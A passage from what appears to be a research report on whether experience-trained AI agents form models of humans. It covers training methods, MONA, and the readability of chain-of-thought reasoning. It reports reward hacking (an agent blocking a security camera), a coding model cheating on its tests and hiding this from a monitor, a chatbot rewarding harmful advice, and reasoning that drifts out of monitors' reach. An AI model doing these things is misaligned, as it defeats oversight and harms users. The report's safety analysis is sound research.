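| Approval and scoring | Scientists accept or reject a plan | Overseer |
| Pre-training on text | GPT-5 designs its first recipes | Already present |

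People who set an agent's targets and limits may control almost everything it does without giving it any reason to predict them. An agent told to hold water at 45°F doesn't need to know why a manager chose that number. It has a reason to predict a person when that person's next decision depends on what it does, such as whether to override it or approve its request.

A lab agent that needs approval for each plan could get more experiments done by learning what reviewers like. If scientists drop research questions that look unpromising, the agent could also keep a project going by predicting which questions will look promising to them. None of the published trials tested whether agents learn to do either.

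### Combining many domains

These systems show that an agent can do valuable work in the physical world with at most an aggregate model of people, but not that it can become general that way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that automated laboratories have completed parts of the research cycle in limited settings but have not produced a general scientist that works unattended. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.

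One could try to build a general agent by training it in thousands of narrow domains. Some of the skills these systems learned would be useful almost anywhere. For example, BCOOLER allowed for a faulty thermometer, and Google's agent dropped a false lead after a control experiment. An agent that ran every kind of plant and lab might learn to design experiments, compare long plans and distrust its instruments. It would then have learned broad abilities mostly from physical systems rather than people, and premise 1 would be false for that sort of generality.

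It still couldn't teach Spanish or sell a house, so whether it counts as general depends on what we want it to do. Silver and Sutton want agents that can adapt to whatever goal a user has, which includes a good deal of teaching and advising. Premise 1 still holds for that kind of generality.

An agent that combined these domains would also have to deal with people. An agent running a single chiller plant can take the price of electricity as given, but one running ten thousand would affect the price and have to consider how suppliers and customers might respond. An agent running many labs would have to order chemicals, share equipment with other users and persuade someone to pay for the next project. If these jobs are kept separate and people coordinate them, the agent doesn't learn the skills that coordination requires.

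Skills also do not transfer easily between sites at present. Evans and Gao warned that a model tuned for one data centre may not suit another. Luo and colleagues used the same basic algorithm at both of their sites, but for each plant they needed a separate description of its sensors, actions and limits, and long discussions with the people who ran it.

### The price of experience

Physical experience is also slow to collect. At 300 samples a day, one cooling plant would need more than 900 years to produce as many data points as AlphaProof's hundred million proofs. A protein lab working at the pace of the GPT-5 experiment would need more than 300 years. The comparison is rough because a proof and a temperature reading aren't equally informative. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies the time needed to repeat experiments as the bottleneck in much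 of life science.

Using more machines would speed up data collection, since a thousand cooling plants could collect a hundred million samples in about eleven months. But the plants would be in buildings with different equipment and occupants, so an agent that pooled their data would have to work out which differences came from the equipment and which from the occupants. Pooling data therefore makes at least an aggregate model of the occupants more useful.

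Developers can save time by starting with a language model, as the protein lab did, but that model already includes a model of humans. They can also train in a simulator. That worked for the plasma controllers at DIII-D, where the physics of the magnets is well understood. In Darmstadt, the simulated network matched the real one's energy use to within about 6% over two days, but the agent still did worse than rule-based control when it moved to the real factory.

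## Ways to keep people out of training

Chiller plants and tokamaks happen to involve few people. Developers who wanted an agent with no model of humans could deliberately design its training to leave people out. They could train it on pure mathematics, in a simulated world, or in the real world with limits on what it observes or what its reward covers. To succeed, they have to keep information about people from reaching the agent or ensure that using this information doesn't increase its reward. Most methods do one of these much better than the other.

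### Learning from a proof checker

AlphaProof's reward depends on people about as little as a reward can. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent works in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that software can check. At each step, the agent sees what it has established so far and what it still has to prove. It then chooses a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward, and receives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher.

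Some tactics split a goal into parts that AlphaProof must prove separately. The return depends only on the longest part. If the two parts need 4 and 6 more steps, the return is −6, but if they need 5 each, it is −5. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly. Nobody's opinion affects the return, so predicting what a mathematician would think of the proof would not increase it.

Information about people still reaches it. Besides the hundred thousand or so human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention, its developers used a great deal of other human material:

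| Stage of training | What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Imitation | Single steps from human-written proofs | About 300,000 |
| Trial and error | Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million |

AlphaProof used more human data than DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero, although Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), an announcement by one of Ineffable's investors, presents it as the latest step in a decade of removing human knowledge from AI. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, whereas AlphaProof's network was trained on billions of words before it attempted a proof. Programmers and mathematicians write comments and explanations for other people, so the network may have learned something about human readers from them. Its later training did not reward developing that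 knowledge, but had no particular tendency to erase it.

AlphaProof needed human problems because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty Go board, from which a program can keep reaching new positions by playing itself. A theorem prover needs a supply of statements to work on. DeepMind used a language model to translate the million human problems into about 80 million formal ones, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each of them. Even a bad translation was useful practice, because it still gave AlphaProof a statement to prove or disprove.

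The cost of doing without human data varies a lot from one domain to another. In Go there was apparently none. Huang and Lin report that DeepMind's program rose from a rating of about 3,700 to over 5,000 when it stopped learning from human games. These are Elo ratings, under which a player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 1,300 points corresponds to a win probability of 0.9994, or about one loss in 1,800 games. DeepMind had also redesigned the program's network, so the change in data doesn't account for all of the lead.

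By contrast, AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, first learned to play the video game *StarCraft II* by imitating recorded human games, and its developers found that it was much weaker without them. A workable strategy takes thousands of coordinated commands, so an agent is unlikely to find many such strategies by accident.

For mathematics, Hubert and colleagues measured AlphaProof's performance when it learned from both human data and experience. With two minutes of computing on one specialised chip per problem, it solved 33% of past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. Its score rose to 58% after a very large amount of practice on generated variations of the harder problems. It solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. There was no comparable run that started without human text, so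 these figures don't measure how much performance would fall without it.

Such a system would also be harder to use. *Thoughts on Human Models* raises this problem for an AI that has mastered theorem proving or atom-by-atom manufacturing but has no model of what people want. People would have to turn each wish into a precise task that makes no reference to human judgement. A city that wants a good bus network might ask for the shortest average journey and get a network that leaves a few villages with no buses. A system that modelled the residents might have inferred that nobody wanted this. Without such a model, the planners have to think of every requirement themselves.

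### Problems without authors

If human problems carry information about people into a formal world, an obvious remedy is to let the system set its own. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that both invents programming problems and solves them. They are of three kinds. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1:

- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input 3, and has to work out the output, 10.
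- In abduction, it gets the program and the output 10, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees that 1 gives 2, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 10, and has to write the program.

The system runs each proposed program before adding the problem to its collection, and rejects programs that contain errors, do something unsafe or give different results each time. It can also check answers by running programs, so it needs no human to set the problems or mark the answers.

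However, the method removes people only from the later training, because the model that invents the problems has already learned from human text. Even the first examples in the collection come from this model. It learned what programs look like from programs that people wrote, many of them to deal with human affairs such as payrolls and train times.

Kumar and Garrabrant noted that designers leave traces in abstract puzzles, and even a solver with no such past could learn from these traces. The traces are stronger in puzzles adapted from practical human problems. They shorten the search for an answer, so a solver has a reason to use them.

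Suppose the answer to every puzzle in a set is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the solver has to test candidates one at a time. Testing them in random order takes 500.5 attempts on average. Now suppose the designers choose one of ten favourite numbers half the time. A solver that tries those first needs an average of 5.5 attempts for half the puzzles and 505.5 for the rest, or 255.5 overall. Learning this habit of the designers nearly halves the solver's work.

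This is a very limited aggregate model. The solver would have learned the same thing from a faulty random number generator that favoured the same ten numbers. The model would be little help in deceiving anyone, but it could grow as the puzzles became richer. Ten thousand scheduling puzzles might teach a solver that nights are for sleeping and that some tasks never fall on Sundays.

A program could generate puzzles at random to avoid this, but most random puzzles are trivial or impossible. The solver learns nothing from puzzles it always or never gets right, so the program can keep only those in between. Difficulty depends only on the solver, so this criterion brings in no human taste. But it also doesn't guarantee that the puzzles will lead to useful results, and a system could spend years on ever harder puzzles about the digits of large numbers. Hubert and colleagues described mathematical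 taste and a sense of what is interesting as open research questions. Developers who want their system to have either will probably turn to human mathematicians for examples.

Developers also shape a system by choosing which versions of it to keep. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. If a system with no human model produces a strange design, its developers will probably reject the design and modify the system. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose designs look good to the developers, including designs with faults the developers don't notice.

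Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from training a system directly on human judgements, and a rough calculation supports them. When developers choose one version out of eight, the choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about their judgement. A hundred such choices convey at most 300 bits, while a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can convey up to a million bits.

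### Worlds generated by a program

An agent can learn to prove theorems or write programs in a formal world. To teach it to move, explore and use tools without meeting people, developers could train it in a simulated world. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest procedural generation, in which a program uses rules and random numbers to build each new environment. They think an AI trained this way would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people.

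Their comparison is convincing up to a point, since a random landscape contains far less about people than a film does. But the rules that generate the landscape can still carry information about people. If a generator makes houses, its doors will be about two metres high and its light switches within reach of an adult's hand. An agent could learn the proportions of the human body from these, but this report counts only a model of what people think or do as a human model. Kitchens laid out for two cooks, or streets with crossings, come closer to providing one because they reflect how people behave.

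Ineffable plans something similar on a much larger scale. Huang and Lin think its agent might rediscover language, science and mathematics in the world the company builds for it. NVIDIA, which is working with the company on computing infrastructure, expects the system to learn from rich forms of experience very different from human language, and says this may require new kinds of network. Lightspeed refers to "engineering environments" that return signals to the agent. These descriptions could fit a world full of simulated characters or one that contains only physics and machines, and the difference matters a great deal for whether the agent would learn to model others.

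Sutton and Javed think that any world built by engineers will be too small. They explain the big world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where one of the hosts said that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, presumably found where they differed from real roads, and corrected them over several rounds. He asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, but ones they build from their own experience and can correct when a prediction fails.

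His proposal would make it harder to keep people out of training. Engineers can leave pedestrians out of a simulator, but an agent trained in it won't learn how to respond to them. If an agent builds its own simulator from experience of real streets, the simulator will include pedestrians, because its predictions would fail without them. Correcting a hand-built simulator against reality has a similar but slower effect, since each correction that concerns other drivers adds a little more human behaviour.

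Commercial developers also have good reasons to make training environments more like real workplaces. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Universes* describes a team that trains models on long and difficult tasks in "ultra-realistic settings". Real offices have colleagues, customers and managers, so a developer that removed them to keep its agents from modelling humans would make the training less realistic.

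### Simulated societies and first contact

An agent trained in a world with no other agents would not learn skills such as negotiation and teamwork. Developers can teach these skills by training many artificial agents in the same world. Kahn reports that Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee Ineffable's science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to cooperate and compete, including teams that played capture the flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*.

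Such a world contains no information about people except what its designers put in, but it strongly rewards an agent for modelling others. The agent may learn that others have goals, can't see through walls and remember how it treated them. All of this is also true of humans, so the agent may need only a few observations to adapt what it knows to them.

Imagine an agent that trained in thousands of simulated towns. In half of them residents kept left in corridors, and in the other half they kept right. In each town, 90% of residents followed the local custom. When the agent enters a real office, it has no idea which custom people follow there. After one person passes on the left, the probability that this is a keep-left building is 0.9. After a second person does the same, it is

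0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99.

The agent has learned a human convention from two encounters. An agent that trained only in keep-right towns might take much longer, because it would not have learned in training that customs can differ.

Capture the flag provides some evidence that what agents learn without people can transfer quickly to play with them. In a 2019 *Science* study, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents only with one another, on randomly generated maps. In a tournament where the agents and 40 people played as teammates and opponents, the agents won more often than the people. But the game's rules set each side's goal, so the agents had little to learn about what people wanted. In Diplomacy, where success depends on unwritten customs, training against copies of itself was much less useful to DORA when it played people.

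Even in favourable cases, an agent could learn only the general features that humans share with the simulated agents. If every agent in its world pursues points, it may not consider that someone might dislike onions, keep a promise that leaves them worse off, or do something just to annoy it. If it has invented a language with the other agents, it will also have to learn a human language, and it can learn that only from people.

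The timing is awkward for safety because developers would test the agent in simulation, before it had a model of humans, and it would form one after release. They could freeze its weights on release, but it might still learn about people, because an agent with a memory can adapt to a new partner within a single game, as Mon-Williams's cooks did. Freezing the weights would also give up the continual learning that Silver and Sutton both want. Training in a simulated society therefore seems more likely to delay a model of humans than to prevent one.

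A simulated world might still be useful as a test of character. Developers could observe how an agent treats weaker agents before it can treat humans the same way. Good behaviour there would be encouraging but might depend on how the simulated world rewards it. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point by sharing food with a weak neighbour, who repays it with 3 points ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 when the agent gives, so training favours generosity. If people take twenty steps to repay a favour, the same gift brings only 3 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and an agent that had learned to calculate this way would stop giving. To distinguish it from an agent with a settled habit of generosity, the developers would have to include some neighbours who could never repay anything.

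### Hiding people from the agent

Some agents have to work in the real world from the start. Developers could still remove people from what these agents observe, for example by blurring faces, leaving out names or giving a robot no microphone.

In principle, this can work completely. An agent can't know more about people than its observations contain. If *O* is everything the agent has observed, *K* is its resulting knowledge and *V* is people's preferences, then

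*I*(*K*;*V*) ≤ *I*(*O*;*V*),

provided that the agent knew nothing about those preferences to begin with. If the observations carry no information about preferences, the agent can't have any. In practice, people leave traces in many other measurements, as the cooling controller showed when it detected a public holiday from the load on its chiller.

Hiding people can also turn their behaviour into unexplained variation, and the agent may benefit from working out what causes it. Suppose a laboratory robot shares an incubator with several researchers, but its developers have removed every record of who uses it. Half of all weeks are busy, perhaps because a deadline is near. In busy weeks, the robot's plates come out late 80% of the time, and in quiet weeks 20% of the time. On Monday morning, the robot expects a late plate with probability 0.5. Each late plate then changes its estimates:

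| Late plates so far this week | Probability that the week is busy | Probability that the next plate is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

By the middle of the week, the robot can plan around the delays, even though it has never observed a researcher. Its estimate of whether the week is busy amounts to an aggregate model of people's working habits, but it may represent this only as the incubator having more delays in some weeks than in others.

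The robot could learn this only because one late plate makes another more likely. If each delay were independent of the last, there would be no hidden cause to track. Withholding observations therefore works best against behaviour that changes unpredictably from moment to moment, and much less well against deadlines, moods and habits, which last long enough for the agent to detect them.

Developers could prevent the inference by removing the agent's memory as well, but this can make the agent much worse at its task. When Mon-Williams and colleagues tested cooks that couldn't see their partners, those without a memory made only about a ninth as many soups as those with one. The cooks with a memory also showed how well an agent can work around a withheld observation. Hiding people would be dangerous in some jobs, such as driving a forklift around warehouse staff.

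### Short horizons and approval

Developers can restrict how far ahead an agent is trained to plan, rather than what it knows. If the news app were rewarded only for the next click, for example, its training would not encourage it to get the user hooked on politics. In theory, an agent with only immediate goals can also succeed without any world model.

A short horizon does not protect against people who immediately approve of bad behaviour, like the simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues. It also rules out most ambitious work, since an agent that values only the next minute has no reason to start an experiment that takes a month.

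Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to recover some of the lost ability in *MONA*, a 2025 paper whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action in state *s* gets credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score:

*r* + *A*(*s*, *a*).

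An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, gives the score *A* by judging how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer can look far ahead, but training never rewards the agent for what actually happened later.

In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. Suppose its program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and very easy tests 95%. Ordinary training rewards the model when the program passes, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is only the overseer's approval. If the overseer scores thorough tests 0.8 and easy ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests, even though its programs will fail them more often.

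Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that MONA prevented this kind of cheating in their experiments, including in a small grid world where an ordinary agent learned to block a security camera so that it could push extra boxes into a hole. An agent trained with MONA gets no credit for the boxes it could push after blocking the camera, so it doesn't need to recognise that blocking the camera is wrong.

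An agent trained with MONA can't learn a long-term plan if its overseer fails to see the plan's value, as the experts failed to see the value of move 37. MONA therefore loses part of what makes learning from experience attractive to Silver and Sutton.

MONA also makes the overseer more important to the agent, because much of the agent's reward may now depend on what one evaluator approves of. By premise 4, the agent benefits from learning to predict that approval. It has less reason to plan a series of actions that will mislead the overseer, but it may still learn that tests with long names and many comments look thorough. MONA therefore makes it harder to keep the agent from modeling its overseer, though this may be a reasonable trade for someone who mainly wants to avoid elaborate deception.

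### Ignoring effects that pass through people

A more selective restriction would let an agent plan months ahead but give it no credit for results that it achieves by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method for this. Developers first identify the parts of the environment that the agent should not use as a means to an end, which the paper calls "delicate" and which might include a user's political opinions. They then train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not come about through those parts.

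Let *Z* be the delicate part, and let *Z*₀ be how it would have developed if the agent had behaved in some harmless standard way. An ordinary agent chooses its policy π to maximise the expected return E[*G*(π, *Z*_π)], where *Z*_π includes the changes that the policy itself causes. The restricted agent maximises

E[*G*(π, *Z*₀)].

In the news app example, *Z* is the user's taste for politics, and the harmless standard is to show gardening articles. Without the agent's influence, the user would keep clicking on 40% of political articles. Showing politics every day then has a value of 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, instead of 7.6, while gardening is still worth 5. The agent chooses gardening and gives up about a third of the return it could have earned by changing the user.

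This removes the reward for influencing people but not the reward for predicting them, so the app still has to learn that its user prefers gardening to politics. The developers also need a model of the user to estimate how the user's tastes would have developed without the app's influence. Carroll and colleagues built such a model to predict how recommendations would shift users' preferences.

The agent may also change people by accident. It has no reason to hook the user on politics, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so if political articles get more clicks for another reason, such as an election. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore intend the method for things that an agent could damage by trying to control them but is unlikely to damage by accident.

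Treating people's minds as delicate causes the most trouble for agents whose job is to change people. Suppose a course of lessons would raise a student's Spanish exam result from 40% to 70%. If the developers treat everything in the student's mind as delicate, they have to train the tutor as if the student learns nothing. Every lesson plan then produces a result of 40%, so the tutor has no reason to prefer a good one. The developers could stop treating the student's knowledge of vocabulary and grammar as delicate, but still treat the student's opinion of the tutor that way. They would still have to decide about the student's motivation, since a tutor can raise results by making Spanish enjoyable or by making the student afraid to miss a lesson.

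## Whether human models learned from experience are harder to read than those learned from text

Suppose the health assistant stops recommending evening runs to a user, and an examiner wants to know why. If the assistant learned from text before experience, it might write "the user seems discouraged" while choosing what to recommend. The examiner could also look for activity in its network that rises when users are discouraged. If it learned only from results, its network might contain a quantity that rises on days when this user will ignore advice, but the assistant would have no name for it.

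Legibility covers three things: whether the agent can put into words what it expects of people (self-report), whether an examiner can find that knowledge in the agent's network (detection), and whether the agent's concepts are the same as ours (concept match). An agent may do well on one and badly on another. For example, a chess program that can't speak may still contain human chess concepts. A fluent chatbot may give a reason for its advice that didn't affect what it advised.

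There is a simple reason to expect experience to make all three worse. To predict the next sentence of a diary, a language model has to track whether the writer is discouraged or just tired, because people write differently in the two states, and it learns the words for the states along with the states themselves. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness needs to tell the states apart only if they call for different advice, and it gains nothing by naming them. Silver and Sutton concede the general point and think such agents could replace human language in their own reasoning, perhaps with continuous or distributed computations.

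### Reasoning in words

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and another program can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons why this works. First, a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down and read it back, so on hard problems some of its reasoning must appear in the text. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though monitors shouldn't rely on this. The text is readable because the models learned from human writing and mostly still use words as people do.

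A long plan that depends on how several people will react would probably leave traces in the text an agent writes, but a quick judgement about one person may not. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval did not have to write any reasoning before picking out the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice.

Korbak and colleagues warn that models' written reasoning may not stay readable. When developers trained chatbots mainly on human writing and human ratings, these shaped nearly all of a model's language. Training on outcomes rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so the reward does not keep the reasoning in ordinary English.

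Sullivan and Koller (2026) formalize this worry in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between how people would respond to a prompt, including their reasoning, and how the model responds. They prove that training only on correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed collection of worked examples does. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit would let the model earn more reward, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance.

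That conclusion is stronger than the proof. Suppose people answer a sum correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer the other 10%. A model writes exactly the reasoning they would write, but gives the wrong answer only with probability ε, whatever it has written. Its drift is

0.9 ln[0.9/(1 − ε)] + 0.1 ln(0.1/ε),

which is 0.37 if ε is one in a thousand, 1.06 if it is one in a million, and has no upper limit as ε shrinks. By this measure a model can drift indefinitely just by becoming more reliable. Sullivan and Koller argue that if a model writes reasoning that would lead people to a wrong answer and then gives the right one, it must be using the words differently. This is plausible for problems that people can't solve, but less so for ones where they make careless slips.

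Their experiments are more informative about readability. They trained three small language models on school maths problems, once to imitate written solutions and once by rewarding correct answers ("outcome training"), with five runs of each. They then cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. They repeated the test using "siblings", which are models from the same family trained in the same way but from different random seeds. A negative figure in the table means that the reasoning was harder to follow after outcome training than after imitation, when both versions solved about the same number of problems.

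| Model | Accuracy after outcome training | Accuracy after imitation | Difference in readability for outsiders | Difference in readability for siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Llama and Gemma became harder to read, even for copies of the same model trained in separate runs, so the runs seem to have drifted in different directions. Qwen did not become harder to read, but it could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift happens when a model has to discover new behaviour. Three small models and one set of problems are too little evidence to establish that, but if it is right, drift will be worst on the tasks where developers most want models to learn from experience.

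None of these problems tested what a model understood about people. But in one example, a Llama model trained on outcomes confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A similar shift in meaning could be hard to spot in a health assistant. "The user is satisfied" might come to mean that the user is about to press the thumbs-up button, and a monitor that read the phrase in its ordinary sense would see no problem.

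### Readable reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

Reasoning can also stay in good English and have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a model's reasoning short after each word or part of a word and making it answer at once. If *p*ₖ is the probability of its eventual answer after *k* of the *T* pieces, the causal importance of the reasoning is

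(1/*T*) Σ *D*(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where *D* measures the difference between the two probabilities. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. A second measure, sufficiency, checks whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together.

Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. A monitor reading the reasoning on those puzzles would have learned almost nothing about how the model solved them.

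Readers also can't easily tell which steps in a chain of thought mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important each step looks with how much it changes the model's chance of success. The text gives a fair indication of the important steps when the answer is wrong, but hardly any when it is right. This is a problem for anyone checking a health assistant whose advice usually works, because the text would usually give little indication of which steps mattered.

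Some of the damage is reversible. Yu and colleagues raised both of their measures with a little training on good written reasoning beforehand. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without any loss of accuracy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. Suppose a model writes four chains of thought for one prompt, and an answer has probability 0.8 after the chain that produced it but almost 0 after the other three. The average probability across the four chains is about 0.2, so the reward for that chain is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4, before an adjustment for the answer's length. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero.

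They tried this on a coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests and hide it from a monitor. The extra training raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In another test, they first trained a large model to keep its reasoning short, which made the reasoning less informative. The method then recovered 56% of that loss on a set of science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. These results make it hard to believe that good performance requires unreadable reasoning, at least at today's level of training, though the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating.

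However, the remedy depends on human text. A model could make its outputs easy to predict by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues penalise it for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This keeps the meanings the words had in the original model. An agent that never learned from text has no such meanings to preserve. It might later learn a language from the people around it, but consequences could then shape what it said, as they shape its other actions. For example, an assistant rewarded for its user's satisfaction could learn to describe the user in terms the user liked.

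A text-trained system has a clear advantage in self-report over an agent that starts without text, though heavy training on outcomes can reduce that advantage.

### What examiners can find in a chatbot

An examiner who doesn't trust what an agent writes can inspect its internal workings. For text-trained models, the usual tool is a probe, the simple classifier that Mon-Williams and colleagues used on their cooks.

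In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a chatbot from Meta's Llama 2 family to recover what it had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social class. The probes did much better than chance. Changing the corresponding activity in the network also changed the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot was using the information. By the grades of human model set out earlier, this is a coarse model of individuals, since it places each user in a few broad categories.

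The study also shows the limits of the method. The researchers chose the four categories, and most of their conversations came from language models playing users. A probe for social class can't reveal whether the chatbot also tracks a user's loneliness, or whether it represents a passing belief, such as a user's mistaken impression that a booking went through. Text-trained models are therefore a weaker benchmark for readability than their fluency suggests, because examiners can find only the parts of the human model that they think to look for.

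A single neuron can respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes it hard for an examiner to read a network one neuron at a time. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A probe combines the activity of many neurons, so it can pick out a concept that no single neuron represents.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence about agents that learned without human examples comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Nobody taught it chess concepts such as the pin and the fork. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts in its network.

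They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and used software to label each one. Some of the labels came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written human ideas such as king safety into it, and the team wrote 116 more. They then trained a probe for each concept at each layer of the network and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For concepts with a numerical value *c*, they scored the probe's estimates *ĉ* by

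*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Probes found many concepts in the network. A probe halfway through its 20 layers could estimate Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an *r*² above 0.75, although the same estimate was very poor early in training. Probes predicted many concepts better from the network's activations than from the board itself, so the network had computed something useful from the position.

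One of the concepts is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes could detect this with accuracy that rose through the layers, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes what its opponent could do and what would follow. This falls short of a model of a person, because AlphaZero had only ever played itself, and a threat of checkmate depends on the rules of chess, not on whether a particular opponent will notice it. But it shows that an agent can learn from results alone to represent another player's options in a form that researchers can read.

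Other concepts were hard to find or missing. Probes for several facts about pawns did badly everywhere in the network. Estimates of threats and of the balance between the two sides' pieces were good in the early layers but much worse in later ones. AlphaZero may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

Sometimes a probe's mistakes revealed how AlphaZero's evaluation differed from Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches to the end of an exchange of pieces before it scores the position, so its formula doesn't need to allow for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero may stop searching halfway through an exchange, so its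 network needs to allow for the capture. The two evaluations were otherwise close, and the researchers could find this difference only because they had Stockfish's exact score for every position.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the concept, because the probe may have found something that usually accompanies it. Researchers can test this by changing the activity the probe reads and watching what the agent does. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bush and others did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent was trained only on reward and had no component for planning, but the study found that it forms a plan and improves it before acting. The researchers could use probes to read from its network which way it intended to push the boxes, and altering that activity could make it follow a different plan.

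The *Overcooked* studies bring this evidence closer to people. Their agents also learned from reward, and probes recovered a partner's speed from one group of agents and a partner's general skill from another. Probes can therefore find information about a partner in agents trained without any human text, although the researchers in these studies knew in advance what they were looking for and could measure it.

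### Teaching an agent's concepts to people

If an agent has a concept that has no human word, a probe for a human concept won't find it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) instead searched AlphaZero's network for its own concepts and tried to teach them to people.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, a list of numbers *v*. If **r**⁺ is the activity in a position where the concept applies and **r**⁻ the activity in one where it doesn't, then *v* should satisfy

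*v* · **r**⁺ ≥ *v* · **r**⁻

for as many pairs as possible while using few neurons. A search like this produces a great many directions, most of them useless. The researchers kept a direction only if another AI agent could learn the concept from examples, and if it contained information that was absent from human games. They then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and were tested again. All four improved. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with four players it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some concepts that are foreign to them.

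But the pupils were among the best chess players alive, and chess suits this kind of work because players have refined its vocabulary for centuries and software can label a position instantly. No such software exists for moods. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on between about 50,000 and 100,000 labelled positions. Asking one user of the health assistant once a day whether they felt discouraged would take 274 years to produce 100,000 answers. Asking 10,000 users would take ten days, but "discouraged" might mean different things to different people, and their answers, unlike a chess engine's count of the pieces, could be wrong.

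### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Capable systems would be easier to examine if they tended to represent the world in similar ways, however they learned. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They found that as image models and language models become more capable, the two kinds of model become more alike in which things are represented as similar. They suggest this happens because all the models are learning about the same world, and only so many ways of representing it work well.

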